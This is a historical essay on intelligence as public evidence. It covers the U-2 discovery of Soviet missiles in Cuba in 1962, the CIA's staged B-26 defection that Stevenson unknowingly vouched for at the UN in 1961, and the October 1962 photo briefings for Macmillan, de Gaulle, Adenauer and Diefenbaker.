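# The 1962 UN Security Council display of U-2 photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba

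## The missiles, the photographs and the Soviet denials

On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council enlarged aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador had dismissed the American evidence as fake. The display took place during the Cuban missile crisis, which began when an American aircraft photographed the sites on 14 October. The most dangerous phase of the crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The display is one of the best-known cases of a government making secret intelligence public in order to be believed. American officials had already shown some of the pictures to allied leaders and newspapers. Before that, a few dozen specialists and advisers in Washington had worked out among themselves what the film showed.

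### What the Soviet Union was installing

The Soviet Union planned to place two types of nuclear-capable ballistic missile in Cuba. The medium-range type, which American analysts called the SS-4, could fly about 1,000 nautical miles, and the intermediate-range type, the SS-5, about 2,200. A memorandum of 16 October, since declassified by the CIA (1992), put the SS-4's range at 1,100 miles. At that range, missiles in western Cuba could hit Washington, 18 bases of the American bomber force and three major naval bases. Only the medium-range missiles arrived. Soviet crews began building sites for the intermediate-range missiles, but American reconnaissance never found any, and analysts later supposed that they had been aboard ships that turned back.

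Placing missiles in Cuba offered the Soviet Union a fast way to increase its missile strength against the United States. Forty launchers there would have raised it by more than 60 percent, much sooner than long-range missiles at home could have, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), a staff study written before Soviet archives opened. Soviet officials instead said their aim was to protect Cuba from invasion. They had some grounds for this, since the CIA had landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and a covert American campaign against Fidel Castro's government was still running in 1962 (Holland, *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, 2005).

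Secrecy mattered because the bases were most vulnerable before they were finished. If the United States found them early, it could blockade the island and stop the remaining missiles and equipment from arriving. If it found them after they were complete, attacking them would risk nuclear retaliation, and Khrushchev could bargain with the missiles already in place. It is less clear how he expected to keep the secret. The 1964 study suggested that Moscow had judged the large sites impossible to camouflage and so relied on misleading statements. Holland, citing a later account co-written by the Soviet general Anatoli Gribkov, writes that Khrushchev wrongly believed the missiles could be hidden. The crews made no serious attempt to cover the sites until after 22 October, and for several weeks the secret depended on what Soviet officials said and where American aircraft flew.

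### The gap in the flights

The U-2 photographed the ground from about 70,000 feet. In the summer of 1962 the CIA flew one over Cuba twice a month. The flight of 29 August found eight anti-aircraft missile sites under construction in the western half of the island, and the flight of 5 September found three more in the centre. The missiles were SA-2s, the type that had shot down an American U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. Two further incidents made Washington still more reluctant to use the aircraft. On 30 August a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Sakhalin, and about ten days later China shot down another, flown by a pilot from Taiwan.

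On the morning of 10 September McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, gave the committee that planned reconnaissance half an hour to say how badly it needed to fly over Cuba. He also asked, Holland reports, whether anyone planning the flights might want to provoke an incident. That evening the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, argued that losing an aircraft over Cuba would weaken the American claim to a right to fly off its coast. The officials then split one long flight into four short ones. Two were to stay over international waters, and two were to cross only the Isle of Pines and the eastern end of Cuba. None covered the interior of western Cuba, where Soviet crews were about to set up the first missiles.

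American officials later blamed the weather, and an internal CIA memorandum of February 1963 attributed the delay in covering the island "solely to the unfavorable weather". The weather was certainly bad. Planners launched a U-2 only when they expected less than 25 percent cloud over most of the important targets, and the only flight between 5 and 26 September brought back no usable pictures. But the same memorandum also records the decision of 10 September and the routes that resulted. Clouds can explain why the four flights took until 7 October, but not why none of them was planned to go where the missiles were. Holland's account, which puts the political decision first, explains the choice of routes better.

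Discovery was delayed by about four weeks. Recognisable missile equipment reached the area around San Cristóbal, some 60 miles west of Havana, on 17 or 18 September. Meanwhile, a Cuban agent had reported very secret work in the hills there, and two refugees had described large missiles heading west from Havana. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that such missiles would come, although the intelligence agencies judged this unlikely in their formal estimate of 19 September. On 4 October he showed his colleagues a map of the areas the cameras had missed. Five days later, after hearing that the chance of losing the aircraft was about one in six, they recommended a single flight over western Cuba, and Kennedy approved it. Holland argues that if the discovery had come a week or ten days later, Kennedy would have learned of the missiles just as the first of them became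 ready to fire.

### From the film to the President

Major Richard Heyser flew across Cuba from south to north on the morning of Sunday 14 October. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Board of National Estimates, records in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972) that Heyser was over the island for six minutes and took 928 pictures of a strip 75 miles wide, and that the best pictures showed details about three feet across. A courier aircraft carried the film from an air base in Florida to a naval laboratory at Suitland, Maryland. Technicians there worked through the night, developing the negatives and copying them onto clear acetate, which specialists could study over a light table.

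The first copies reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), a CIA-run centre in Washington, shortly before ten on Monday morning. By four in the afternoon its photo interpreters, who were trained to identify and measure objects in aerial photographs, were almost certain that they had found large surface-to-surface missiles. Ray Cline, a CIA official, telephoned Bundy that evening, at about nine by Kent's account and about ten by Cline's own. The line was not secure, so Cline had to refer to the missiles indirectly. Bundy let the President sleep while the interpreters kept working. He told Kennedy at 8:45 on Tuesday morning, and shortly before noon Arthur Lundahl, the director of NPIC, showed the pictures to Kennedy and his advisers.

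Some arithmetic shows what the interpreters had to work with. The scale of a vertical photograph is the focal length of the lens divided by the height of the camera. The focal length usually given for the U-2's main camera is 36 inches, and 70,000 feet is 840,000 inches, so

scale = 36 / 840,000 ≈ 1 / 23,300.

A missile 20 metres long directly beneath the aircraft made a mark about 0.86 millimetres long on the film. The smallest visible detail, three feet on the ground, was about 0.04 millimetres on the film.

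The interpreters could not see a bare missile either. Lundahl's written report of 16 October, also released by the CIA, describes at least eight canvas-covered trailers at one wooded site, each about 67 feet long and 9 feet wide, or 80 feet long with the tow bar. At a resolution of three feet, such a trailer is about 22 resolvable details long and three wide, which is enough to measure but gives an untrained eye very little to recognise.

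The interpreters therefore began with the trailers' surroundings. Four objects near the trailers looked to them like erectors, the machines that lift a missile upright for firing. The objects stood roughly in a line, with gaps of about 850, 700 and 450 feet, and one trailer had backed up to the westernmost. Around them were some 60 vehicles, 18 more trailers or vans, 40 tents and four buildings under construction. An encampment a few miles away held at least six more of the long trailers. The Americans estimated that a Soviet battalion had four missiles, so eight trailers at one site were consistent with two battalions. The trailers' position beside spaced erectors, among the vehicles and tents of a military unit, ruled out most of the other things that long trailers might have carried.

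Analysts then used length to narrow down the type of missile. Kennedy taped the Tuesday meeting, and the transcript in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) records him asking Lundahl how he knew what kind of missile this was. "The length, sir," Lundahl answered. Sidney Graybeal, the CIA's missile specialist, had brought pictures of the equivalent weapons being paraded through Moscow. The National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, reproduces a CIA reference photograph of an SS-4 in Red Square. Analysts could work out each type's dimensions from such pictures and compare them with the objects in Cuba. The trailers were too big for the Soviet missile with a 350-mile range. That left two types, one about 68 feet long with a range of up to 700 miles and the other 73 feet long with a range of 1,100 miles.

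The measured 67 feet seems to favour the shorter missile, but Graybeal explained that Soviet crews could move a missile without its nose cone. The cone would add four or five feet, bringing the length close to the longer missile's 73. On the film, the difference between the two types was less than a tenth of a millimetre. On the first day, the interpreters were therefore confident that these were ballistic missiles able to reach the United States, but could not yet tell which of two ranges they had. Many of the CIA's evaluations of the missiles also drew on Soviet documents supplied by Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, and no one could publicly reveal that source while he was still in Moscow.

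The photographs could not settle other questions. Graybeal's colleagues had looked hard for nuclear warheads and found nothing, not even a fence around the missiles, so the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, inferred that the warheads had not arrived. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962) notes that firing required hard, stable platforms, and that the photographs could not establish whether the site had them. Bundy thought missiles without warheads might be "in that sense a bluff", but added that they were no less offensive to the United States, which could not prove they were a bluff. The next morning two senior officials, General Maxwell Taylor and George Ball, who had the best photographs and interpreters available, wondered aloud whether the whole thing might be a mock-up meant to draw the Americans into acting. McCone's notes record that nobody supported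 the idea.

### What Soviet officials had said

By then the two governments had been arguing for six weeks about the word "defensive". Kennedy classified weapons by what they could do. On 4 September he announced that Cuba had received anti-aircraft missiles with a range of 25 miles and torpedo boats carrying short-range missiles, but that there was no evidence of ground-to-ground missiles or any other "significant offensive capability". He said "the gravest issues would arise" if it were otherwise, and repeated the warning in stronger terms on 13 September.

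The Soviet government replied on 11 September, between these two statements, in an announcement it had "authorized" its news agency, TASS, to make. It declared that the arms sent to Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes", applying a different test, based on what a weapon is for. By that test, a missile that can destroy Washington is defensive so long as its owner means only to deter an attack. The government also complained that the United States treated its own weapons in other countries as lawful but denied others the same right. The comparison had some force, since about fifteen American Jupiter missiles stood in Turkey, next to the Soviet Union, and Washington regarded those as defensive.

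Photographs could not have refuted the statement if it had stopped there, because they can establish a missile's length, and from that its range, but not the intention behind it. But the statement also said that the Soviet Union had "no need" to station the weapons with which it would answer an attack in Cuba or any other country, because its rockets were powerful enough to make foreign launching sites unnecessary. This did not strictly rule out stationing them there. In 1964, CIA analysts considered an even more charitable reading, in which missiles in the Soviet Union would answer an attack on that country and missiles in Cuba would answer an attack on Cuba. They rejected it because the statement also claimed that Soviet forces could defend their friends from Soviet territory, and they called the passage "seriously misleading". The John F. Kennedy Library's *President Kennedy's appointments,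 October 16, 1962* (1996) reproduces the passage in which Bundy read parts of the announcement aloud at the first crisis meeting and found it very hard to reconcile with what the interpreters had just described.

Soviet officials' private assurances came closer to addressing Kennedy's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told an American official on 6 September that all the weapons were "defensive". On 13 October, after another American had reminded him of the distinction, he said that his country was not shipping offensive weapons to Cuba and understood the dangers of doing so. A junior Soviet official also returned from Moscow with a message from Khrushchev for Kennedy that the Soviet Union would never send Cuba weapons "capable of reaching American targets". The 1964 study, which took this episode from a newspaper column,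 called the message a "flat lie" because it made a promise about range, which could not be explained away by a special meaning of "defensive". The study also called the lie stupid, because Khrushchev was bound to lose his credibility as soon as the missiles were discovered.

The most famous of the assurances came from Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, who called on Kennedy on 18 October, two days after the President had seen the photographs. The American and Soviet accounts of the conversation agree on this subject. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Memorandum of Conversation with Andrei Gromyko* (1962) records that Gromyko read from a prepared text. It said that Soviet aid served solely "the defense capabilities of Cuba" and its economy, and that training Cubans to handle "defensive armaments" was "by no means offensive". He added that the Soviet government would never have taken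 part if it had been. Gromyko's own report to Moscow, *From the cable on the conversation between Gromyko and Kennedy* (1962), refers to "exclusively defensive armaments" that could not threaten the United States. He never mentioned missiles. Taken literally, his remarks about training covered only arms that Cubans were learning to use, whereas Soviet crews manned the missiles. But Kennedy had publicly explained what he meant by offensive, and Gromyko offered no other meaning.

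Kennedy, for his part, concealed the photographs from Gromyko because his advisers had not yet settled on a response. He read Gromyko part of his statement of 4 September and said that the United States presumed the weapons to be defensive. Gromyko took the reading as a sign that the Americans believed him. The next day he told Moscow that the situation was "completely satisfactory", in a cable later published by the Cold War International History Project.

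Four days later, at seven in the evening on Monday 22 October, Kennedy spoke to the country on television and radio. He announced that the Soviet Union was preparing offensive missile sites in Cuba and that the United States would impose a naval blockade on weapons shipments to the island. He called it a "quarantine" because "blockade" sounded more provocative. He also called for immediate meetings of the Security Council and the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of American republics.

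In his speech, Kennedy disputed the Soviet assurances. The text reproduced by the European history archive CVCE has him quoting TASS's claims that the arms sent to Cuba were for defensive purposes and that the Soviet Union had no need to place retaliatory weapons there. "That statement was false," he said, and he also called false what Gromyko had told him in his office the Thursday before. He told his audience that the government had "unmistakable evidence" of the missile sites, but he did not show them a photograph.

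## The false photograph Stevenson showed in April 1961

On Saturday 15 April 1961, hours after bombers attacked three Cuban airfields, Stevenson showed the United Nations a photograph of a B-26, an American-built twin-engined bomber, and pointed out its Cuban air force markings. He said that pilots defecting from Castro's air force had apparently carried out the raid and then landed in Florida. When he spoke, Stevenson did not know that the CIA had organised the raid to prepare for the Bay of Pigs invasion two days later, and had staged the defection to hide the American role.

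### A defection planned in advance

The CIA had trained about 1,400 Cuban exiles to invade the island and overthrow Castro. Kennedy insisted that nothing should connect the operation with the United States. According to an internal CIA history, officials wanted deniability because they feared censure by the United Nations or the Organization of American States. The cover story was therefore meant to deceive Stevenson's audience at the UN, among others.

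The planners wanted to destroy Castro's aircraft before the exiles landed, but air strikes were especially hard to disown because the United States would have to explain where the bombers came from. In early April the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA agreed on a small raid two days before the landing, made to look like the work of defecting Cuban pilots. According to the National Security Archive's chronology of the operation, *The Bay of Pigs Invasion/Playa Girón*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked this compromise because a small raid would accomplish little and might alert Castro. On 5 April Kennedy approved the general idea of fake defections.

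The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume X, Cuba, 1961-1962*, a collection of declassified documents, includes the CIA's plan of 12 April. Under the plan, a Cuban pilot would land a B-26 at Miami shortly after the first strikes and ask for asylum. He was to say that two other pilots had deserted with him in bombers of their own, and that the three had strafed aircraft on the ground before leaving. The pilot told this story in Miami. He added that he and his friends had decided to act on Thursday 13 April, the day after the date of the CIA's plan, because they suspected that one of their group had betrayed them.

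The planners chose the B-26 mainly because Castro's air force also flew it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a CIA front company, Intermountain Aviation, bought the exiles' bombers from US Air Force surplus, and that they carried Cuban colours and markings as a disguise. According to Time's *Cuba*, published the week after the invasion, the organisers fired a few bullets into the bomber bound for Miami. The pilot landed with one engine needlessly feathered, its propeller blades turned edge-on to the wind as if the engine had failed. Time exposed the trick but still called the aircraft "an old Cuban B26", although it was one of the exiles' own. Johnny Lopez, a veteran of the invasion, recalled in National Geographic's *After 60 years, Bay of Pigs disaster still haunts veterans who fought* that the exiles had 17 of the bombers, "but they had other plans for one of them".

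Eight other B-26s did the bombing. The CIA had intended to send 16, but Kennedy told its head of covert operations, Richard Bissell, on 14 April to make the raid "minimal", according to Bissell's memoirs. Five of the eight returned to base, one landed on Grand Cayman and one crashed into the sea. The eighth, short of fuel after attacking an airfield at Havana, landed at the Boca Chica naval air station near Key West.

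Two bombers in Cuban markings landed in Florida that morning. The one at Miami had attacked nothing. The one at Key West had bombed Cuba, but its landing in Florida was unplanned. Neither had taken off from a Cuban airfield. A former CIA man quoted by the A-Mark Foundation later said both belonged to the exile air force the agency had trained in Nicaragua.

In New York, José Miró Cardona, president of the exiles' Cuban Revolutionary Council, announced that the raiders were members of the Cuban Air Force whom his council had encouraged. This seemed to be independent confirmation of the markings and the pilot's statement, but the CIA was behind both and had hired a public relations firm to handle the exile groups' announcements. Two days before the announcement, Miró Cardona had complained to two American officials that there must be a military plan he did not know about.

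### What Stevenson knew

State Department documents show that several days before the invasion, four officials told Stevenson about the operation in general terms at the American mission in New York. One was Tracy Barnes, a senior CIA official responsible for covert action. Stevenson came away with the "definite impression" that Washington would do nothing to embarrass him while the United Nations was debating Cuba. He knew that an operation was coming, but not that it would begin with an air raid and a false defector. ParaScope's *A Deniability Debacle*, an online account of the episode, is therefore not quite right in saying that nobody had briefed him on the plans.

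In a memorandum of 11 April, Barnes suggested a cautious answer to questions about American involvement. The government could point out that there had been many allegations, that officials had denied them all and that nobody had proved any. It could add that it would consider any specific evidence of impropriety. Barnes noted that "all agreed" to use the same position in New York. The answer was evasive, but it contained no claim about a particular aircraft that reporters could inspect.

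Cuba had complained to the United Nations in October 1960 that the United States was planning aggression against it. The General Assembly had postponed the complaint until the spring, and the Security Council had declined to act on a similar one in January, as Feron reported in *U.N. Meets Today On Cuban Charges* (1961). The Assembly's First Committee, which dealt with political questions, was due to discuss the complaint on Monday 17 April, but after the raid it met on Saturday afternoon instead. Raúl Roa, Cuba's foreign minister, accused the United States of aggression, and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative, supported him.

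Stevenson denied the charge and cited Kennedy's promise of 12 April that American forces would not intervene in Cuba "under any conditions". He then said that the two bombers in Florida belonged to Castro's air force "to the best of our knowledge", and that their pilots had reported taking off from Cuban airfields, according to Kenworthy's (1961) New York Times report, *U.S. Avoiding Questions On Cuba Bombing Details*. The State Department volume's summary of the session leaves out the photograph, but ParaScope describes Stevenson displaying a picture of one of the planes and pointing to its markings. The plane was probably the Miami bomber, since newspapers had already published pictures clear enough to show its number.

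The photograph was authentic and showed a bomber with the markings that Stevenson described, but his account of it was false. The aircraft did not belong to Castro's air force, and its pilot had not defected. The markings showed only how somebody had painted the aircraft, and the CIA's plan depended on people taking them as proof that it was Cuban. Flashback Miami's *Brigade 2506 at the Orange Bowl* (2016) reproduces an archive photograph from 1961 whose caption still gives the false account, describing a "Cuban Air Force Plane" that "defecting airmen" had landed safely in Miami.

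It is less clear whether anyone deliberately misled Stevenson. The encyclopedia article *Bay of Pigs* says that the White House misinformed him on purpose. Stevenson himself complained that the State Department had "hastily concocted" his answers, which he revised at the last minute on the assumption that the attackers were defectors from inside Cuba. David Phillips, the CIA's propaganda chief, later wrote that he was horrified to see Stevenson "taken in by the hoax" and wondered why nobody had warned him. Phillips's surprise suggests that the CIA had not planned to fool the ambassador. The people who knew about the false defector may simply have failed to tell Stevenson.

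### How the story came apart

Reporters could examine the bomber at Miami, and it did not look as if it had just been in combat. Time reported that one reporter saw dust and undisturbed grease on the bomb-bay fittings, which would hardly have survived the loading and dropping of bombs. The electrical connections to the rocket mounts were corroded. The guns were uncocked and had not been fired.

The aircraft also had the wrong nose, because Castro's bombers were B-26Cs with transparent noses and the exiles flew B-26Bs with solid ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the CIA's planners either did not know about the difference or paid it little attention. Unlike the dust and corrosion, which were visible only from beside the aircraft, the nose would show in any good photograph of the front. Anyone who knew Castro's bombers could have used such a photograph to challenge the story the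 markings were meant to support.

Statements by the exiles and the American authorities made matters worse. Szulc (1961), in *Asylum Granted To Three Airmen*, another New York Times report, compared their versions on Sunday 16 April. The Miami pilot's statement implied that three aircraft had taken part, while the exile council's spokesmen spoke of six and said that some had landed in a "foreign country". That night the council said that a jet trainer had also bombed Santiago. The spokesmen were closer to the truth in one respect, since several of the real raiders had gone to another country, but their version did not fit the story that the CIA had written for the pilot.

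Kenworthy asked how Miró Cardona could have known about the mission in advance if the pilots had decided on it only on Thursday. He also asked why the immigration authorities were withholding the Miami pilot's name when published photographs clearly showed his face. Officials in Miami said they were protecting the fliers' families. This made little sense, because if the men had deserted from Castro's air force, Castro would have known who was missing.

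On Sunday, at a funeral for seven people killed in the raid, Castro said that none of his bombers had been stationed at Camp Libertad, the airfield from which two of the supposed defectors had come. He challenged Kennedy to produce the pilots at the United Nations. Washington did not respond that day. The men stayed in hiding, and the immigration director in Miami would not comment on a report that they had left the country.

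Stevenson had begun to doubt the story by six o'clock on Sunday evening, little more than a day after his speech. But the deception still worked in some places. "Authoritative sources" in Washington were still assuring Kenworthy that at least one of the planes was Cuban and had taken off from Cuba. Keesing's Record of World Events, an international news digest, still attributed the raids to the Cuban Air Force in an account written after the invasion.

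### Stevenson's complaint and his second speech

That Sunday evening Stevenson sent a secret telegram to Rusk and Allen Dulles, the CIA director. The State Department has published it in full. He wrote that he was "greatly disturbed" by clear indications that at least part of the raid had come from outside Cuba. If the Cubans proved it, he wrote, nobody would believe that such an attack could have happened without American complicity. He warned of "another U-2 disaster". In May 1960 the US government had claimed that the U-2 shot down over the Soviet Union was a weather aircraft, and had to abandon the story when Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot.

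Stevenson asked why the raid had taken place two days before the scheduled debate, and why nobody had warned him and given him "pre-prepared material with which to defend us". He did not object to the covert operation itself. According to the encyclopedia article *Bay of Pigs*, his complaint led Kennedy to cancel the next day's air cover for the invasion. The telegram may have influenced Kennedy, but Stevenson did not ask for a cancellation in it. Castro's forces greatly outnumbered the exiles, and the article also cites the CIA's later finding that the lost air cover was not "the chief cause of failure".

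The exiles landed early on Monday, and Roa and Stevenson faced each other again that day. The New York Times' *Excerpts From Statements Made by Roa and Stevenson to U.N. Political Committee* (1961) records that this time Roa held up photographs of American anti-tank guns, carbines, machine guns and a long-range radio. He said some of these weapons could be sold abroad only under treaties between governments, so their presence in Cuba implicated Washington.

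Roa's pictures also depended on their captions, since a photograph of an American carbine does not establish who sent it to Cuba. But he told the delegates where they could check his claims. Thousands of the weapons were on display in a square in Havana, where he said they had astonished foreign diplomats. He also read out a list of Manhattan addresses where he said recruiters had signed up men for the invasion.

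Roa was right that the United States was responsible for the invasion, but he said that the invaders had come from Guatemala and Florida, when they had trained in Guatemala and sailed from Nicaragua. Stevenson took advantage of the error and denied that any offensive had started "from Florida or from any other part of the United States". Time called this "only the most technical denial", but Stevenson went further, calling Roa's charges "totally false" and saying that the United States had committed no aggression against Cuba. He had believed the story he repeated on Saturday, but when he made these denials on Monday he knew about the operation and had serious doubts about the raid.

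Stevenson's reputation had already come up in the debate. He had twice been the Democratic candidate for president and was well known as a writer. On Saturday Roa had said that he knew Stevenson's books, was surprised by his attitude and concluded that there must be two Stevensons. In his reply on Monday, Stevenson quoted Roa's earlier condemnation of the Soviet invasion of Hungary and joked that "even two Stevensons are no match for one Roa".

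The United States was struggling to win over the committee even before the raid. On 12 April, Latin American delegates objected strongly to its draft resolution on Cuba, and Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico said the draft's one-sidedness showed that Washington was not taking them seriously. After the landing, by Time's account, Zorin pressed Stevenson all week about American involvement. Distrust spread at home too. On 10 May the New York Times ran an editorial titled "The Right Not to Be Lied To". *Cuba versus CIA* (Light and Marzani, 1961), a pamphlet hostile to the agency, cites it as a rebuke to officials for their falsehoods about the invasion. A commission that Kennedy appointed to study the failure concluded that no one could plausibly have denied American support for an operation of that size.

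It is hard to say how much of this damage came from the photograph. Cuban forces defeated the exiles within three days and displayed prisoners and captured American weapons, which would have discredited the official denials anyway. The harm to Stevenson was more personal because he had vouched for an aircraft his own government had disguised. Zorin reminded him of it in October 1962.

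## Showing the photographs to allied leaders and newspapers, 22–24 October

Before Kennedy spoke on 22 October, American envoys took the photographs to the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada. Over the next two days the American embassies in London and Paris showed many of the same pictures to journalists. Most of the leaders accepted Kennedy's account before looking at the evidence, but the journalists and the leader of the British opposition were sceptical at first.

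Sherman Kent, who went to Paris himself, describes the plan in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*. The British were to be told about twelve hours before the speech, the French and Germans about four hours after the British, and the Canadians later still. In each capital an ambassador or special envoy would deliver a letter from Kennedy and a copy of the speech, and a CIA officer would bring the photographs and answer questions. A few senior CIA officials worried that foreigners would not find the pictures credible, so they asked the briefers to record how each audience reacted. Two of the briefers wrote long memoranda within days. These are unusually good evidence of what people said at the briefings, although the writers were also reporting on their own performance.

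On Sunday 21 October the group bound for Europe left on a presidential aircraft, with former Secretary of State Dean Acheson as its most senior member. Kennedy had asked him to see President Charles de Gaulle because the new American ambassador to France was still travelling there by ship. Acheson (1964), in *Dean G. Acheson Oral History Interview*, recalled that armed guards covered the photographs whenever an Air Force officer walked past, although the Air Force had taken them. London newspapers carried the photographs on 24 October.

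### Macmillan, de Gaulle and Adenauer

Chester Cooper, a CIA officer who had once been posted to London, went with the American ambassador, David Bruce, to see the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at about half past twelve on Monday. Cooper reported on the trip in the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 29*. Macmillan first remarked, more to himself than to Bruce, that the British had lived for years in the shadow of annihilation and that the Americans would get used to it too. He then took care to explain that he was not being unsympathetic. After Cooper described the missiles, Macmillan said that if Kennedy was convinced, "that was good enough for him". He looked at the photographs for only a few seconds.

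Macmillan already knew some of the news. The CIA had briefed several British intelligence officials in Washington on 19 October, and two days later Kennedy told the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, about the missiles over lunch. According to the National Security Archive, Ormsby-Gore was the first senior foreign diplomat to learn of them. Macmillan's doubts were about the American response. He thought a blockade would be hard to enforce and solid support at the United Nations hard to get, and he wondered whether Kennedy should have confronted Khrushchev with the evidence in private.

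De Gaulle received Acheson at five that afternoon. According to the French minutes, published as the Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962), he read Kennedy's letter and the first part of the speech, then listened to Acheson. De Gaulle replied that the missiles could only be aimed at the United States, that a threatened country was entitled to defend itself, and that France could not object to a blockade. Two CIA men came in with maps and photographs only after he had said this.

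The minutes omit the meeting's best-known remark, and the surviving versions of it seem to come from Acheson. He told Kent soon afterwards that de Gaulle had said he needed no evidence, because Kennedy would not have sent a man of Acheson's eminence to misinform him. In the version from the 1964 interview, de Gaulle said that "a great nation like yours" would not act if there were any doubt about the evidence, and that he would look at the pictures later. Acheson was a famous storyteller, so the exact words are uncertain. But in both versions de Gaulle trusted the claim because of who was making it, and the French minutes confirm that he had made up his mind before he saw a photograph.

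Kent had dreaded the briefing because everything he had to show was visual and de Gaulle wore very thick glasses after a cataract operation. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14*, Kent reports that it went well. De Gaulle recognised the map symbol for an anti-aircraft missile site and pointed out others. He used a reading glass to study Soviet MiG-21 fighters on an airfield and called the photograph remarkable. He used the glass again on pictures of IL-28 bombers, some still in their crates. Kent then showed him two medium-range missile sites and an intermediate-range one.

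Kent describes de Gaulle using a magnifying glass to look at aircraft, which an old soldier could recognise, but does not mention him using it on the missile sites. Acheson remembered a closer inspection, in which the Americans compared every detail of the missiles with pictures of the same weapons in a May Day parade. He also recalled that de Gaulle asked how high the camera had been. When told it was 65,000 feet, de Gaulle began to say that France had nothing like it, then stopped himself.

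The pictures probably did not change de Gaulle's policy. Acheson says that de Gaulle, after studying them, promised that France would support Kennedy "in every way in this crisis". The French minutes do not record this promise. In them, de Gaulle says twice that France does not object, and observes that Kennedy was notifying France rather than consulting it.

Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, responded even more quickly. According to the State Department's *Telegram 1199 from Bonn, October 22*, he had barely finished Kennedy's letter when he exclaimed that it came as no surprise and that "the President had to do it". R. Jack Smith, a CIA officer, then showed him the photographs. Adenauer asked whether Smith was his real name, and whether the missiles were "warm or cold", meaning how close they were to being ready to fire. The ambassador, Walter Dowling, reported that the material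 obviously impressed Adenauer.

Adenauer also hoped that the Americans could some day publish part of their evidence, and he suggested that capturing a Soviet ship carrying military equipment would make an overwhelming impression on world opinion. He had a point, because the public could recognize a shipload of weapons without the expert explanation that a photograph of a missile site requires.

### Diefenbaker and the question of proof

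John Diefenbaker, the Canadian prime minister, was harder to persuade. Kennedy sent Livingston Merchant, a former ambassador to Canada, who arrived with CIA officer William Tidwell at five o'clock on Monday, two hours before the speech. Merchant described the meeting in the State Department's *Memorandum of conversation between Canadian Prime Minister Diefenbaker and Merchant, October 22*. He suggested starting with the photographs, but Diefenbaker insisted on hearing about the speech. Diefenbaker objected strongly to the draft's description of Gromyko's assurances as "dishonest and dishonorable", a phrase Kennedy dropped from the speech. Howard Green, the minister for external affairs, asked why Washington had moved so fast from its statements in September and how it knew there were so many missiles.

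Diefenbaker went through all the photographs Tidwell brought out, paying particular attention to the dates. He asked whether the Americans had any pictures of the missile bases from before 15 October, and when they had first received a report from the ground. Earlier photographs could have shown how recently the sites had appeared, and a report from somebody in Cuba would not have depended on the aircraft or the interpreters. The Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *John Diefenbaker with John Kennedy* describes him as doubting the intelligence at first and asking for more photographs, which may refer to the same exchange.

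Diefenbaker also suspected a political motive. "Let us face facts," he told Merchant, "an election is on in the United States". Merchant replied that domestic politics could not conceivably have influenced Kennedy. By then, in Merchant's judgement, Diefenbaker had moved from "skepticism bordering on antagonism" to a friendlier and more cooperative attitude, and the change had begun during the discussion and after the photographs. The pictures probably mattered more in Ottawa than in London, Paris or Bonn. But Diefenbaker did not commit to supporting Kennedy, despite several pointed questions.

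While they talked, Diefenbaker made notes, then tore them up and threw them on the floor. Tidwell gathered the pieces when he checked the room for secret papers. One line, quoted in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, reads "How to present proof of/threat to/UN or OAS". That evening Diefenbaker told the Canadian House of Commons that an "independent inspection" was the only sure way for the world to get the facts. He suggested that the eight unaligned members of an international disarmament committee might visit Cuba. The proposal surprised the Americans because he had not mentioned it to them. The next day he explained that he had wanted a plan ready in case the Soviet Union used its veto or denied that the missiles were there, and that he had not been questioning Kennedy's facts.

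Kent thought the note showed Diefenbaker's initial disbelief, which the photographs then removed. Tidwell connected it with the inspection proposal, which seems a better explanation. Diefenbaker called for an inspection after he had seen the pictures, and in the note he asked how to prove the threat to other people. He had just spent an hour and a half questioning the men who brought the evidence, a chance few governments at the United Nations would get.

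### The North Atlantic Council and the intelligence services

At ten that night in Paris, Acheson and Kent briefed the North Atlantic Council, where NATO governments are represented. Acheson read out a prepared statement. Kent had orders not to show any photographs, so he passed round only a map of the parts of the Americas that the missiles could reach. He had cut it out of a secret report and trimmed off the code words, and one of the representatives kept it. The representatives asked about the missiles' performance and readiness, but nobody asked how the Americans knew about them. The Belgian representative made the liveliest complaint, having heard on the radio that the NATO commander had put the alliance's forces on alert without consulting the council. He withdrew it because the radio report was wrong.

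The council therefore saw no photographs, yet it expressed no more doubt than Macmillan or Adenauer, who had seen them. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the photographs were not what persuaded the allied governments. The meeting ended shortly before Kennedy spoke, and a diplomat with private doubts might well have waited for instructions from home.

On Tuesday morning Cooper briefed the Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together Britain's intelligence agencies. He noticed no scepticism, but the Air Ministry was anxious to have its own photo interpreters analyse the pictures, and a team of its officers got a closer look that afternoon. Cooper does not report what they concluded. Kent, who later mentioned the request, took it as professional interest rather than suspicion.

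These officers were much better placed than Macmillan or de Gaulle to judge whether a long shape under canvas was a missile, but they still depended on the Americans for the pictures. NPIC's interpreters had viewed acetate copies in overlapping pairs, which let them see the ground in three dimensions. Kent wrote that even the best paper prints of the missile sites "conveyed next to nothing in themselves". An outside specialist with good prints could check whether the objects looked like Soviet equipment, but would have needed other information to confirm where and when the photographs were taken.

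On Tuesday Kent briefed General Jacquier, the director of the French secret service, and a few of its senior officers, and found no hint of doubt. They did not even question the photographs of the intermediate-range site and the cruise missiles, though Kent admitted that accepting these photographs depended more on trust than on what was visible in them.

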